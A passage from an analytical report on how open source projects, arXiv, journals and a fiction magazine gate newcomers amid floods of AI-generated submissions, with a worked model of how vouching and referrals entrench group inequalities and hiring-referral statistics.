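The 439 unexplained cases are about a quarter of the total, although Raskin and colleagues describe them as most of it. Outside the two projects with the most cases, about a tenth are unexplained. Many of the stated reasons concern the work itself. Maintainers wrote that 122 pull requests contained changes that made no sense to them, 92 were pointless and 76 duplicated another pull request. In 141 cases they cited a breach of the project's AI policy.

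Other reasons are harder for an innocent newcomer to answer. In 54 cases bots objected that a pull request looked AI-generated, as some maintainers also did. In 12 cases a bot at Transformers objected to the author's profile, relying on signs such as a new GitHub account and an unusual number of projects copied within 24 hours. The copying may well indicate automation, but a beginner is also likely to have a new account.

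Some bots give rejected authors a chance to try again. One at Refined GitHub, a browser extension, tells them, "If you're human and tested it, include a screenshot/video/gif". A genuine contributor can do this in a few minutes without knowing anybody at the project. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, invites authors to resubmit if they think its bot made a mistake. These offers help only people who read the message and try again, and few authors in the study even protested.

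These totals partly reflect the habits of two teams, because Transformers and Click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs, supply about 42% of the cases. Nobody knows how many of the 1,074 authors were genuine newcomers. Most had just one pull request in the collection, which could come from a sincere beginner or from someone trying out an AI tool. Estimating a rate of false exclusion would require knowing how many of the refused changes were good.

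The count of 76 affected projects out of 10,000 is a minimum, because other maintainers may close AI-generated contributions without labeling them. But if the problem really is limited to a small share of projects, a project that copies a well-known project's strict rules for contributors could turn newcomers away without ever having faced a flood.

The studies by Afroz, Raskin, Robles and German, and Yang don't measure the effects of the gates by country, gender or income. Afroz and colleagues recorded survey respondents' gender but did not compare men's and women's chances of getting a pull request merged. Robles and German's warning that vouching will favor people who resemble the maintainers is therefore still a prediction. Vouch could make it easier to test, because researchers could compare the people on a project's public list with those whose pull requests the script closed. But many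 profiles don't state a country, and income would be even harder to find out.

### The maintainers' case

Maintainers usually defend these gates by citing their limited time. The team behind Oh My Zsh, a collection of add-ons for the command line, wrote that "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation", in a policy that Yang and colleagues quote. FastAPI's maintainers call low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort", comparing them to the floods of traffic that attackers use to knock websites offline. In Robles and German's collection, 34 of the 42 projects that ban AI contributions cite the burden on maintainers, as do 30 of the 34 projects that allow them under conditions.

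The maintainers of the programming language Zig, like the Godot Foundation, object that reviewing AI-generated code wastes teaching meant for possible future colleagues. One mentor in Afroz and colleagues' study used to enjoy helping beginners with their mistakes but now felt the mentors were "doing free work for robots to validate their code". Another could once tell from a patch what had confused its author, but found that AI-written code hid this.

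Maintainers can also point out that they never promised to review anything. As Robles and German explain, an open source license gives everyone the right to use, change and share the software, but not the right to have their changes considered. Someone turned away by a project can still publish a modified copy.

That last argument answers the claim that outsiders are entitled to contribute, but it doesn't show that closing the project is wise. Someone who keeps a modified copy has to carry the change over to each new version and gains no standing in the original project. The argument about teaching also supports a narrower rule than closure. Zig's maintainers ban AI contributions but don't require newcomers to have an insider's approval, so a stranger who writes the code by hand can still get a review. Their rule depends on people telling the truth about how they wrote the code. Requiring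 someone to vouch for newcomers avoids that problem, but it also stops the honest beginners whom the maintainers say they want to teach.

Filtering newcomers doesn't protect reviewers from insiders, who can ask for more of their time than most newcomers could. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. A member of the project's technical steering committee had generated it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from the project.

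Afroz and colleagues draw a different lesson from the comparison with attacks on websites, where engineers try to filter out harmful traffic while keeping the site available to everyone else. For open source, they suggest asking contributors why a change is necessary, how it works and what alternatives they considered. These questions should be easy for a newcomer who has studied the problem and tedious for somebody sending changes to fifty projects. Afroz and colleagues don't say how soon AI agents will learn to answer them convincingly, and somebody at the project still has to read the answers. Robles and German worry about where future maintainers will come from, but they don't recommend a return to unrestricted pull requests, because the work of reviewing them would return too.

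Most practitioners would not choose vouching or identity checks. Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers, listed 11 possible measures, and asked 229 open source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated quality checks | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious red flags unread | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their changes | 67% |
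| Requiring contributors to disclose AI use | 63% |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's mission | 60% |
| Flagging risky submissions by signs such as account age or size | 58% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | 43% |
| Requiring verified identity or an endorsement | 39% |
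| Sharing out the sorting of submissions among more people | 34% |

Respondents reported their intentions, and they may differ from practitioners who did not respond. The low score for identity and endorsement may not show concern for outsiders, since Afroz and colleagues rate that measure as demanding a lot of work, while automated checks mostly use systems that projects already run. More than half of the respondents were willing to flag submissions by signs that include the age of the sender's account, a check that takes maintainers little work but counts against newcomers. The least popular measure would give strangers more people to read their work, but it depends on volunteers with the time and skill to help, whom an overloaded project lacks.

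## Endorsement and reputation in research and publishing

Endorsement was one of the less popular measures among open source practitioners, but the research archive arXiv has required it for years. Since January 2026, most newcomers have had to ask a person for an endorsement. arXiv holds about three million preprints, which are papers shared before peer review, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is suitable but don't peer-review it.

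### How the endorsement rule changed

An author needs an endorsement before posting a first paper in any arXiv field. Most newcomers used to get one automatically by registering with an email address from a university or research institute. arXiv stopped this for mathematics on December 10, 2025, and for all other fields on January 21, 2026. Automatic endorsement now requires both such an email address and an earlier arXiv paper in the same field. In mathematics, a paper that a co-author submitted counts if the newcomer has claimed it on the site, according to arXiv's help page *Math Endorsement*. Everyone else has to find an established author to endorse them.

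Another help page, *How do I become an endorser?*, explains that endorsers typically need two to five papers in the field that first appeared on arXiv between three months and five years ago. The three-month wait protects newcomers from endorsement requests, and the five-year limit removes people who have stopped using arXiv.

Endorsers vouch for fairly little. They should know the author or see the paper, and they check that the paper suits the field and that the author knows the field's basic facts. They don't have to read the paper closely or confirm that it is correct. One endorsement also covers the author's later papers in that field, although moderators can still reject any of them.

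arXiv's stated reason is a rise in fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. Ralph Wijers, then chair of its editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, in remarks that Library Learning Space (2026) reposted. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, had described the problem a few months earlier to Singh (2025). Moderators used to see at a glance whether an author knew the field, which Ginsparg calls "career review" as opposed to peer review. Language models now write abstracts that look reasonable, so a moderator may have to follow the whole argument to find out that it makes no sense.

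Ginsparg also told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters, and that relying on institutional addresses did little to stop them. Ginsparg's son had asked a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content, along with advice to submit it to arXiv from an institutional address. Alumni and hospital staff can have such addresses without doing any research.

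### Who can find an endorser

A doctoral student whose adviser posts regularly on arXiv can get an endorsement with one email. Only arXiv papers count towards becoming an endorser, so a student whose adviser publishes only in journals has to look further, as does a researcher at a small college where nobody else uses arXiv. People who change fields also need a new endorsement. A physicist with forty arXiv papers now needs an economist's endorsement to post a first paper in economics, whereas a university address used to be enough.

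The formal rule changed less for independent researchers, since most had no institutional address and already needed a personal endorsement. *Open Letter* (2026), by one such researcher, reproduces an exchange with arXiv's support staff from the week or so before the change. The researcher disclosed a disability, asked for an accommodation, and proposed that arXiv accept such papers provisionally and review them itself. The staff answered that they could not make exceptions and kept no list of endorsers beyond what the site shows. By the researcher's account, they never addressed the proposal. Since January, independent researchers have also had to compete with newcomers from universities for the same endorsers' time.

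People without contacts can write to strangers. arXiv suggests that they look up related papers, whose pages show which authors can endorse, but it considers emailing large numbers of them inappropriate. Suppose that each stranger has a 5% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one of n strangers agrees is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 23% for five emails and 64% for twenty. A polite newcomer who respects arXiv's etiquette is then much less likely to get in than someone who ignores it.

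Some endorsers help strangers. Monperrus receives many requests and says generative AI has increased them. He publishes three conditions for an endorsement: the author must have a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, send a complete draft, and have that draft pass an automated AI review. A good researcher with no contacts could meet all three if they can complete LinkedIn's identity check. But arXiv requires neither the profile nor the AI review, so another endorser might endorse the same stranger after a quick look at the paper, or refuse all strangers. arXiv's endorsement rule has also moved some of the screening from its moderators to its authors, who are just as busy.

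Contacts mattered at arXiv well before language models. *Automating the Horae* (2016), a study of how arXiv decides what belongs there, found that its filters and moderators could flag or reclassify papers by authors who had little contact with a research community or worked on unorthodox topics. Even the outsiders in the study admitted that arXiv worked well most of the time. arXiv points out that people who fail to get an endorsement can still post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals. But younger researchers in the study increasingly saw an arXiv listing as a form of certification, which a personal website can't provide.

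### Fewer newcomers but more papers

The best evidence on the new rule comes from *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (Wang, 2026), which tracked first-time submitters in 143 subject categories from July 2024 to mid-April 2026. After the change, newcomers arrived at a rate about 13% lower than they otherwise would have. Other versions of the statistical model gave falls of 11% to 18%. The differences between fields were much larger.

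| Field | Estimated change in newcomers' entry | Average number of co-authors per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | −48.9% | 14.1 |
| Economics | −48.7% | 2.8 |
| Computer science | −21.4% | 13.9 |
| Statistics | −11.5% | 3.8 |
| Mathematics | −6.2% | 2.4 |
| Physics | −6.1% | 89.6 |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | −5.1% | 8.6 |

Only the falls in the first three fields are statistically distinguishable from zero. Wang argues that the rule shuts out more people in fields where researchers have few co-authors, because newcomers there are less likely to know an endorser. The table doesn't support this very well. Mathematicians have the fewest co-authors, but their field barely changed. Quantitative biology lost almost half its newcomers, even though its researchers have more co-authors than most.

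A simpler explanation may be that fields differ in how many people use arXiv. Many biologists post preprints on bioRxiv instead, and many economists use SSRN, so a newcomer to either field can know plenty of published researchers but nobody who is allowed to endorse. Almost any mathematics student will know an eligible endorser. Exclusion might also be more common in countries where few researchers post on arXiv, but Wang compares fields, not countries, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

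Wang measured newcomers relative to all submissions, so the 13% doesn't directly count missing people either. If newcomers send 20 of 100 papers one month and 20 of 120 the next, their share falls by a sixth even though they sent the same number of papers. Established authors probably did post more in 2026, since *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports a sharp rise in submissions per author at open repositories. But the rate in computer science dropped by about 20% right at the January date, and a gradual rise in other people's output wouldn't cause a sudden drop. In quantitative biology, the number of newcomers also fell, from 3.3 a day to 1.5.

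Wang suggests that the missing biologists went to bioRxiv, which had not changed its rules. Submissions there rose from about 178 a day to 202, which rules out a general slump in biology. But arXiv lost fewer than two newcomers a day in quantitative biology, while bioRxiv gained about 24 papers a day, so nearly all of the gain must have come from elsewhere. Some of the missing newcomers may have switched servers, and others may have given up.

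Nobody has assessed the papers that the missing newcomers would have posted, so the share of newcomers wrongly excluded is unknown. Some of the newcomers were surely people Wijers wanted to discourage. If Ginsparg is right about where the surge came from, even a rule that removed only generated papers would have reduced the number of newcomers.

The rule has done little to reduce total submissions. arXiv received about 26,000 in September 2025, then a record, and 40,363 in September 2026. Newcomers send only about a fifth of all papers, so even a true 13% fall among them would cut the total by less than 3%. An endorsed author can also keep submitting without another endorsement. In October arXiv capped each author's monthly submissions but still received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

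Moderators therefore have more work than before the change. Boboris writes that the September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the growing number of papers held for closer review puts a major strain on staff and volunteers. They might have had even more to do without the endorsement rule, but it solves only a small part of their problem and is a large obstacle for some newcomers.

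### The language rule and the one-year ban

arXiv introduced two other rules at around the same time. In November 2025 it announced that papers in other languages would need to come with an English translation. Idrissi, a critic of the policy, calls it in effect a soft ban on scientific publishing in other languages. The cost to authors is lower than it would have been a few years ago because arXiv accepts machine translations that are faithful to the original, as Slator reported. An author who reads little English will struggle to tell whether a translation is faithful, though, and may have to ask a colleague who reads it well.

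The other rule bans authors from arXiv for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, set out the penalty in a post that 404 Media reported. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot text, such as an offer to make changes. After the year, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the author's papers before arXiv will. Sigurðsson says this last condition depends on the case and usually ends after three accepted papers.

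An endorsement rule can stop a careful newcomer who knows nobody and let in a careless professor. The ban can penalize the professor's carelessness, and the newcomer can avoid it by checking every reference, which takes time but no connections. It can still fall on careful people, because arXiv usually holds all the co-authors responsible. A student who trusted a colleague to compile the bibliography could lose a year of posting. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv doesn't suspend everyone and lets the collaboration identify and discipline the person who posted it.

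The ban may affect many of the same groups as the endorsement rule. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on four archives. They measured how much the share of references they couldn't match to any real work had risen since before language models became common, and treated the increase as invented by AI. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers by 2022 than those on comparable papers. Authors working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of invented references. These are group averages, though, and arXiv has to find evidence in a particular paper before it bans anyone.

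Zhao and colleagues estimate, using data from before the ban, that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past moderation. The Next Web notes that the ban will not catch people who use language models to fabricate data or to write plausible but empty papers. Requiring acceptance by a journal may not help much either. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

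### When reviewers can see the author's name

arXiv sends people it turns away to journals and conferences, but a stranger may be at a disadvantage there too. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote a paper. In double-blind review, they don't. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, compared the two at a computer science conference that accepted 15.6% of its submissions. Four members of the program committee reviewed each paper. Two could see the authors' names and institutions, and two could not.

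Before reviewing began, committee members bid for the papers they would like to review. Those who could see the authors' names typically bid for 22% fewer papers than those who couldn't, and they favored papers from top universities and companies. They were also more likely to recommend accepting certain papers. Their odds of doing so were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities, and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. If a paper has a 20% chance of a recommendation when reviewers can't see who wrote it, that chance rises to about 29% when they can see that the author is famous, or about 34% when they can see that the paper is from a top company.

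These figures alone can't show that the reviewers were wrong to favor well-known authors, whose work may have been better in ways the other two reviewers missed. Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided this problem by having all their reviewers assess the same paper. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance manuscript by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

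The paper was equally good under either name, so the reviewers must have been too kind to Smith, too harsh to Inoua, or both. For newcomers, the more important comparison is between 48% with no name and 65% with Inoua's, because it shows that an unknown name was worse than none. The experiment used one paper in one field, and few authors are as famous as Smith. Some reviewers may also have reacted to what Inoua's name suggested about the author's background, not only to its unfamiliarity.

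AI writing tools may be adding to the advantage of well-known researchers. In Zhao and colleagues' data, real scientists credited in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than scientists credited in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also went disproportionately to productive and highly cited authors. Institutions that use citations to decide whom to trust may partly be measuring which names a language model repeats most often.

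### A magazine that kept taking work from strangers

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had to choose between known authors and strangers in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. By February 20, it had received about 700 genuine stories that month and about 500 that its editor, Neil Clarke, judged to be machine-written. Clarke closed submissions that day. The magazine paid for every story it published, and many senders of the machine-written ones seemed to be people from outside science fiction who were following online advice about easy ways to make money.

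Clarke wrote on Twitter that the magazine could easily limit submissions to people who had submitted before. That would have kept out most of the new senders with almost no work for the staff, but Clarke rejected it because it would in effect have banned new authors, whom the magazine's future depends on. Clarke also turned down submission fees, which would have driven away too many legitimate writers, and identity checks, which were too expensive and did not work in some countries.

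The magazine reopened in March to everyone, including people who had never published a story. Clarke had written software that looks for signs of generated submissions, much as a spam filter does, and moves suspicious ones to the back of the queue. Generated stories kept arriving, and Clarke has had to keep adjusting the software as they change. A new writer whose story it flags by mistake has to wait longer but can still get a reading if the staff reach the end of the queue, whereas a list of known authors would have excluded that writer.

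## How unequal networks become unequal access

Unlike a list of known authors, a vouching rule lets some newcomers in, but who gets in depends partly on whom they already know. If insiders mostly vouch for people like themselves, an imbalance among insiders can last for many years, even if everyone they admit does good work.

### Who has useful contacts

The sociologist Mark Granovetter surveyed residents of a Massachusetts town and found that they got more than half of their jobs through social contacts, as Calvó-Armengol and Jackson recount in *The Effects of Social Networks on Employment and Inequality*. He also argued that acquaintances, or weak ties, are often more useful than close friends. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while acquaintances know people outside that group.

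Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and four colleagues tested this idea in a 2022 study that MIT News reported. LinkedIn had randomly varied its "People You May Know" suggestions for more than 20 million members, so that some members formed more weak ties and others more strong ones. The researchers measured how often members later joined a company where a new contact already worked. New contacts helped most when they shared a moderate number of connections with the member, and the benefit fell beyond about ten shared connections. The random variation mattered because simple correlations in the same data had made strong ties look more useful.

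An outsider may therefore need only an acquaintance inside, not a close friend. But telling someone about a vacancy takes an insider almost no effort, while vouching for them puts the insider's reputation at risk. *Missing Links* (Rubineau and Fernandez, 2013) cites research in which employees kept job news from contacts who might embarrass them. Acquaintances are probably less useful where insiders answer for the people they admit than at a project like Ghostty, where a maintainer may approve a stranger after reading one request.

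A contact also needs to have something to offer. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that a person's social capital depends both on how many people they can call on and on what those people have. A programmer with 500 friends has nobody to vouch for a pull request if none of them works on open source software.

Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social Capital I*, used 21 billion Facebook friendships to measure social capital across the United States. One of their measures, economic connectedness, is the share of better-off people among poorer people's friends. According to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation, it is among the strongest known predictors of whether poor children in an area will move up the income scale, and a much stronger one than the study's other measures of social capital. The researchers expect that poor children would have 20% higher incomes as adults,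 on average, if they grew up in counties as well connected as the average well-off child's county.

This comparison between places shows that contacts with better-off people are unevenly spread, and that poor children tend to stay poor in places with fewer of them. It doesn't prove that the friendships raised anyone's income, and a Facebook friend may not be willing to vouch for anybody.

### A small model of vouching

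When insiders vouch for people like themselves (homophily), an imbalance among insiders becomes an imbalance among the people they admit. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how this happens.

Suppose that a group, such as programmers from one region, makes up 30% of outsiders but only 10% of insiders. Its members are as skilled as everyone else. Every insider gives a share h of their vouches to outsiders from their own group and spreads the rest at random among all outsiders. If g is the group's share of insiders and q is its share of outsiders, its share of the vouches is

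v = h × g + (1 − h) × q.

With h at 0.6, the group's share of vouches is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 18%. If there are 1,000 outsiders and 100 vouches, the group's 300 members get 18 and the other 700 outsiders get 82. A member of the group has a 6% chance of getting a vouch, about half the 11.7% chance for other outsiders.

No insider in the model dislikes the group or misjudges anyone's work. Insiders from the group favor their own as strongly as other insiders favor theirs, but there are too few of them to give the group equal access. The people who get in may all be excellent, so the reviewers would see nothing wrong with the gate.

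Now suppose that a tenth of the insiders leave each round and newly vouched people take their places. After one round the group's share of insiders rises from 10% to 10.8%. The gap between its share of insiders and its share of outsiders shrinks from 20 percentage points to 19.2, a fall of 4%. In general,

next gap = (1 − 0.1 × (1 − h)) × current gap.

If the gap shrinks by 4% each round, it takes about 17 rounds to halve. In a project that replaces a tenth of its insiders each year, going from 10% to 20% takes about 17 years, and reaching 25% takes another 17.

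| Share of vouches kept for own group (h) | Group's share of vouches at the start | Its members' chance of a vouch, compared with other outsiders' | Rounds for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Equal | 7 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 82% as high | 8 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 51% as high | 17 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 32% as high | 69 |
| 1 | 10% | 26% as high | Never |

Even with no homophily, the gap takes seven rounds to halve because most of the old insiders are still there. When h is 1, insiders vouch only for their own group, and each group replaces itself exactly.

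To gauge h in practice, Rubineau and Fernandez draw on studies that compared the people employees referred with applicants who had no referral. At a call center, women made up 65% of the applicants without a referral, 75% of the people women referred and 56% of the people men referred. The men still referred mostly women, but fewer than one would expect without homophily. At a factory and a technology firm, employees' referrals also leaned toward their own sex, by about 11 to 13 percentage points. All these figures correspond to an h between about 0.14 and 0.30 in the model.

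An h of 0.6 is therefore too high for gender, at least at those three firms. At 0.2, members of the group would have 82% of other outsiders' chance of a vouch, a real disadvantage but much smaller than a halving of their chances. Homophily by country, language or university could be stronger, since many people know almost nobody from some countries, whereas nearly everyone knows both men and women. Nobody has measured these kinds of homophily for vouching in open source projects.

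### Which assumptions matter

The model assumes that a vouch is the only way in. Suppose instead that one in five new insiders gets in through open review, and that the group supplies 30% of these newcomers because it supplies 30% of the good work. The gap then halves in about 34 rounds even if every vouch stays within a group. With h at 0.6, it halves in 13 rounds instead of 17. A small open route makes the most difference where homophily is strongest.

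Keeping a route open to people without a vouch gives reviewers more to read. Suppose a project needs ten good newcomers a round, and that 40% of submissions from people with a vouch are good, compared with 5% of those from strangers. Finding all ten through vouches means reading about 25 submissions. Finding eight through vouches and two through open review means reading about 60. If nobody on the project has time to read the extra 35, the fairer rule won't last.

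The model also assumes that both groups favor their own equally. Suppose instead that the minority group's few insiders spread all their vouches at random, perhaps because they worry about looking biased, while other insiders keep h at 0.6. The gap then becomes permanent, with the minority's share of insiders settling at about 15% and never reaching 30%.

Finally, the model assumes that outsiders keep trying. If members of the group get discouraged and stop applying, their share of outsiders might fall from 30% to 10%. They would then make up 10% of insiders, 10% of outsiders and 10% of the people who get vouches, and the gate would look fair. A project that compares only the people it admitted with the people who applied would miss those who gave up.

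### Why institutions rely on contacts and outsiders give up

In the vouching model, insiders' choices carry no information about skill. Economists have built fuller models in which such choices are informative, which helps explain why institutions use referrals at all. *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (Montgomery, 1991) assumes that good workers tend to know other good workers. If so, an employer who is happy with an employee has reason to hire that employee's friends. Referred workers earn more as a result, and the workers left without a referral are less productive on average.

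In Montgomery's model, an employer who prefers referrals is using real information, and a project that trusts its best maintainers' vouches could be doing the same. The preference should grow as other evidence gets worse. According to *Job Market Inequality*, firms do rely more on referrals when they find it hard to monitor employees' performance, and this disadvantages women because their referral networks are weaker. But everyone in Montgomery's model has a job, so it doesn't cover people whom nobody hires.

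In the main example of Calvó-Armengol and Jackson's 2004 model, each person has a 10% chance each week of hearing directly about a job, and each employed person has a 1.5% chance each week of losing theirs. Unemployed people take any job they hear about, while employed people pass the news to a randomly chosen unemployed contact. A person with no contacts is unemployed 13.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a person with one contact.

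A contact has to be employed to be much use, because an unemployed friend who hears of a job will take it. People who know each other therefore tend to be in or out of work at the same time. A long spell of unemployment is a bad sign even for a capable person, since it suggests that their friends are also out of work and have no job openings to pass on.

Calvó-Armengol and Jackson then let people decide at the start whether the job market is worth the training and searching it requires. When one person drops out, their friends lose a source of job news, and some of them may drop out too. In a network of 16 people who all know one another, 9.7% drop out if everyone starts with a job and 68% if nobody does. The two groups are otherwise identical, but the one that starts without jobs has lower employment from then on.

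Most of the difference between 9.7% and 68% comes directly from the poor start, because the example counts a person's initial job status as part of what they gain by staying. Of the 68%, only 8.7 percentage points are people who leave because others have left. In a network of four, where each friend matters more, the figure is 21.7 points. The example supports the idea that leaving can spread, but how far it spreads depends heavily on the assumptions.

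Something similar could happen when a project requires newcomers to be vouched for. Learning a large codebase well enough to fix it can take months, and a programmer may reasonably ask whether anyone will read the result. Someone probably will if the programmer has a friend who got in last year and can help, but a programmer whose three friends tried and heard nothing would do better to work on something else. The project can therefore lose contributors it never refused.

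### How uneven referrals lower output

*The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) shows that uneven referrals can reduce both fairness and the quality of work. A project that relies on contacts may therefore become less fair without getting better work in return.

In their model, every firm has one worker about to retire, who refers one person from the next generation. The firm learns how productive that person would be, then either hires them or hires someone at random from a pool. The pool contains everyone without a referral and everyone whom other firms have rejected. The rejected people lower the pool's average productivity, so firms expect less of everyone in it, including the people without referrals, who are on average as productive as anyone else.

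A person's first referral is useful because the firm can hire them if they are good and turn to the general applicant pool if they aren't. A second referral for the same person adds nothing to output. If the person is good, the first firm would have hired them anyway, and if not, both firms have used a referral on somebody they don't want. The second referral does raise a good worker's wage, because two firms compete to hire them.

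Now suppose that one group holds most of the jobs and refers only its own members. Many of its members get several referrals while many people in the other group get none, so firms examine fewer people in total. For example, imagine two groups of 100 people each, with 100 referrals between them that fall at random within each group. If each group gets 50 referrals, about 79 people get at least one. If one group gets 90 and the other gets 10, only about 69 do. Firms then look at about ten fewer people for the same number of referrals, and they will miss some good ones.

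So referrals themselves raise output in this model, and the loss comes from concentrating them on the group that already has the jobs. The loss may be smaller at a single open source project than in a job market, because insiders can see on a public list who has already been vouched for. Even there, insiders who have vouched for the best people they know may move on to weaker acquaintances while contributions from better programmers they don't know go unread.

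Bolte and colleagues also describe an exception, in which people have to pay for training before they know whether they will get a referral. Members of the disadvantaged group have less to gain from training, and if it costs enough, none of them will train. In one such example, output is highest when the advantaged group holds nearly all the jobs, because only its members have any skills. Opening more jobs to the disadvantaged group would not raise output then, unless doing so also gave its members a reason to train.

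If there are no training costs and firms find it worthwhile to hire from the pool as well as through referrals, the gap in the referral model eventually closes, even when people refer only their own group. In the vouching model, the gap is permanent when people vouch only for their own group, because there is no pool. If one group favors its own more than the other does, the gap may persist even with a pool, much as the group's share of insiders stalled at 15% in the vouching model.

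While a gap lasts, it can also mislead people about ability. More of the advantaged group's workers got their jobs through referrals, and firms check referred people before hiring them, so that group's employed members are more productive on average even though the two groups are equally able. A maintainer who judges newcomers by the insiders they resemble could likewise mistake the result of past vouching for a difference in talent.

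As a remedy, Bolte and colleagues suggest telling firms which people in the pool have already had a chance through a referral. Firms would then favor people who haven't had that chance over those whom other firms rejected, which in the short run raises both total output and the disadvantaged group's employment. A project could likewise give priority to submissions from people it has never refused. This would work badly against spammers, though, because someone who opens a new account after every refusal would always appear never to have been refused.

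Hiring more people from the disadvantaged group, even once, can have lasting effects because the new employees refer others. In most cases, a small increase raises both the group's employment and total output in every later period. A larger increase can briefly backfire. When referrals reach more people, firms also reject more people, which worsens the applicant pool. Firms then accept weaker candidates who have referrals, most of whom still come from the advantaged group.

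### Could the group's own insiders close the gap?

So far, we have assumed that every insider vouches equally often. Rubineau and Fernandez argue that firms can influence who makes referrals, and so keep the practice while removing most of its tendency to segregate jobs. If members of the under-represented group refer more often than their colleagues, homophily helps the group.

They simulated a firm that found half its applicants through referrals, in a job where 65% of the other applicants were women. They based their assumptions about employees' behavior mainly on the call center. Women there were 20% more likely than men to refer someone, and employees hired through referrals were about four times as likely to refer someone as other employees. Employees were also about twice as likely to leave if someone they had referred had left. Under these conditions, referrals tilted the job further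 toward women, as much as a 12% preference for women in hiring would have.

The best combination in the simulation used three changes and cut that effect to 2.6%, a reduction of 79%. Men, the under-represented group, referred more often than women. The difference between employees with and without a referral was smaller, and the ties between referrers and the people they referred had a stronger effect on whether either of them left. Getting men to refer more had the strongest effect by itself, but the 79% reduction required all three changes.

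In the vouching model, suppose that each insider from the group vouches a times as often as each other insider. The group's insiders then give a share s of all vouches, where

s = a × g / (a × g + 1 − g),

and the group receives h × s + (1 − h) × q. With h at 0.6, the 20% difference from the call center raises its share of vouches only from 18% to 19%. If its insiders vouch twice as often, the share is 23%, and the gap halves in 8 rounds instead of 17. Even when h is 1, the gap halves in about 10 rounds, whereas before it never closed.

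The argument therefore holds in the model only if the difference in vouching is large. To give 30% of the vouches at the start, the group's insiders would have to vouch almost four times as often as everyone else. In a project with 100 insiders, ten people would have to give 30 of every 100 vouches. They would have to spend more time checking newcomers and answer more often for someone who turned out badly. If they kept vouching even twice as often as everyone else forever, the group would end up with 54% of the insiders, so the project would need to stop encouraging the extra vouching as the gap closed.

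The under-represented group won't necessarily refer more than the majority group without encouragement. At the call center, the majority group referred more, and at the factory, Rubineau and Fernandez report no significant difference in referring between men and women.

Changing who may vouch would spread the work better. A project that uses Hashimoto's software can let helpers vouch as well as maintainers. If 30% of the people who can vouch came from the group, the group would immediately get 30% of the vouches, whatever the value of h, and nobody would have to vouch more often than anyone else. Reviewers would have no more submissions to read. But the current insiders would have to choose the helpers, and they are likely to start with people they already know.

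## What hiring studies show about referrals

In the vouching model, a small open route for people without contacts greatly narrowed the gap between groups. Most employers still have such a route because anyone can apply for their advertised jobs, so a referral improves a candidate's chances but is rarely required.

### Do employers rely more on referrals now?

Employers have more applications to read. Most of the figures come from companies that sell recruiting software, which use data from their own customers and profit from employers' worries about volume. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) used 109 million applications recorded by one of these companies, Ashby, and found that employers received about 120 applications per hire in early 2021, 319 at the end of 2024 and 291 in early 2026. Employ's *Hiring Benchmarks Report*, which covers 6,640 of that company's customers, found that the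 average job drew 257.5 applications in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before. *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a 'vicious cycle'* (Fore, 2026) reports that among customers of Greenhouse, a third company, applications per job rose by 111% between 2022 and 2025 while the number of recruiters fell by 56%.

Employers overwhelmed by applications might turn to their employees' contacts. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports that Sanjay Beri, who runs the security company Netskope, advises job seekers to skip applications and get to know someone on the inside. Career websites often repeat the claim that referrals produce 30% to 50% of hires, as National University's *67 hiring statistics* does.

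Records of actual hires show a lower share for referrals. Among Ashby's customers, referrals fell to about 17% of hires by early 2026, while direct applications rose from 38% in early 2021 to 52%. Employ's customers made 7.5% of their 2025 hires through referrals and 60.6% through direct applications, a share that had barely changed in a year. Referrals made up 11.6% of hires by Greenhouse's customers, according to the podcast *Greenhouse Benchmark Report with Sharawn Tipton, Chief People Officer*.

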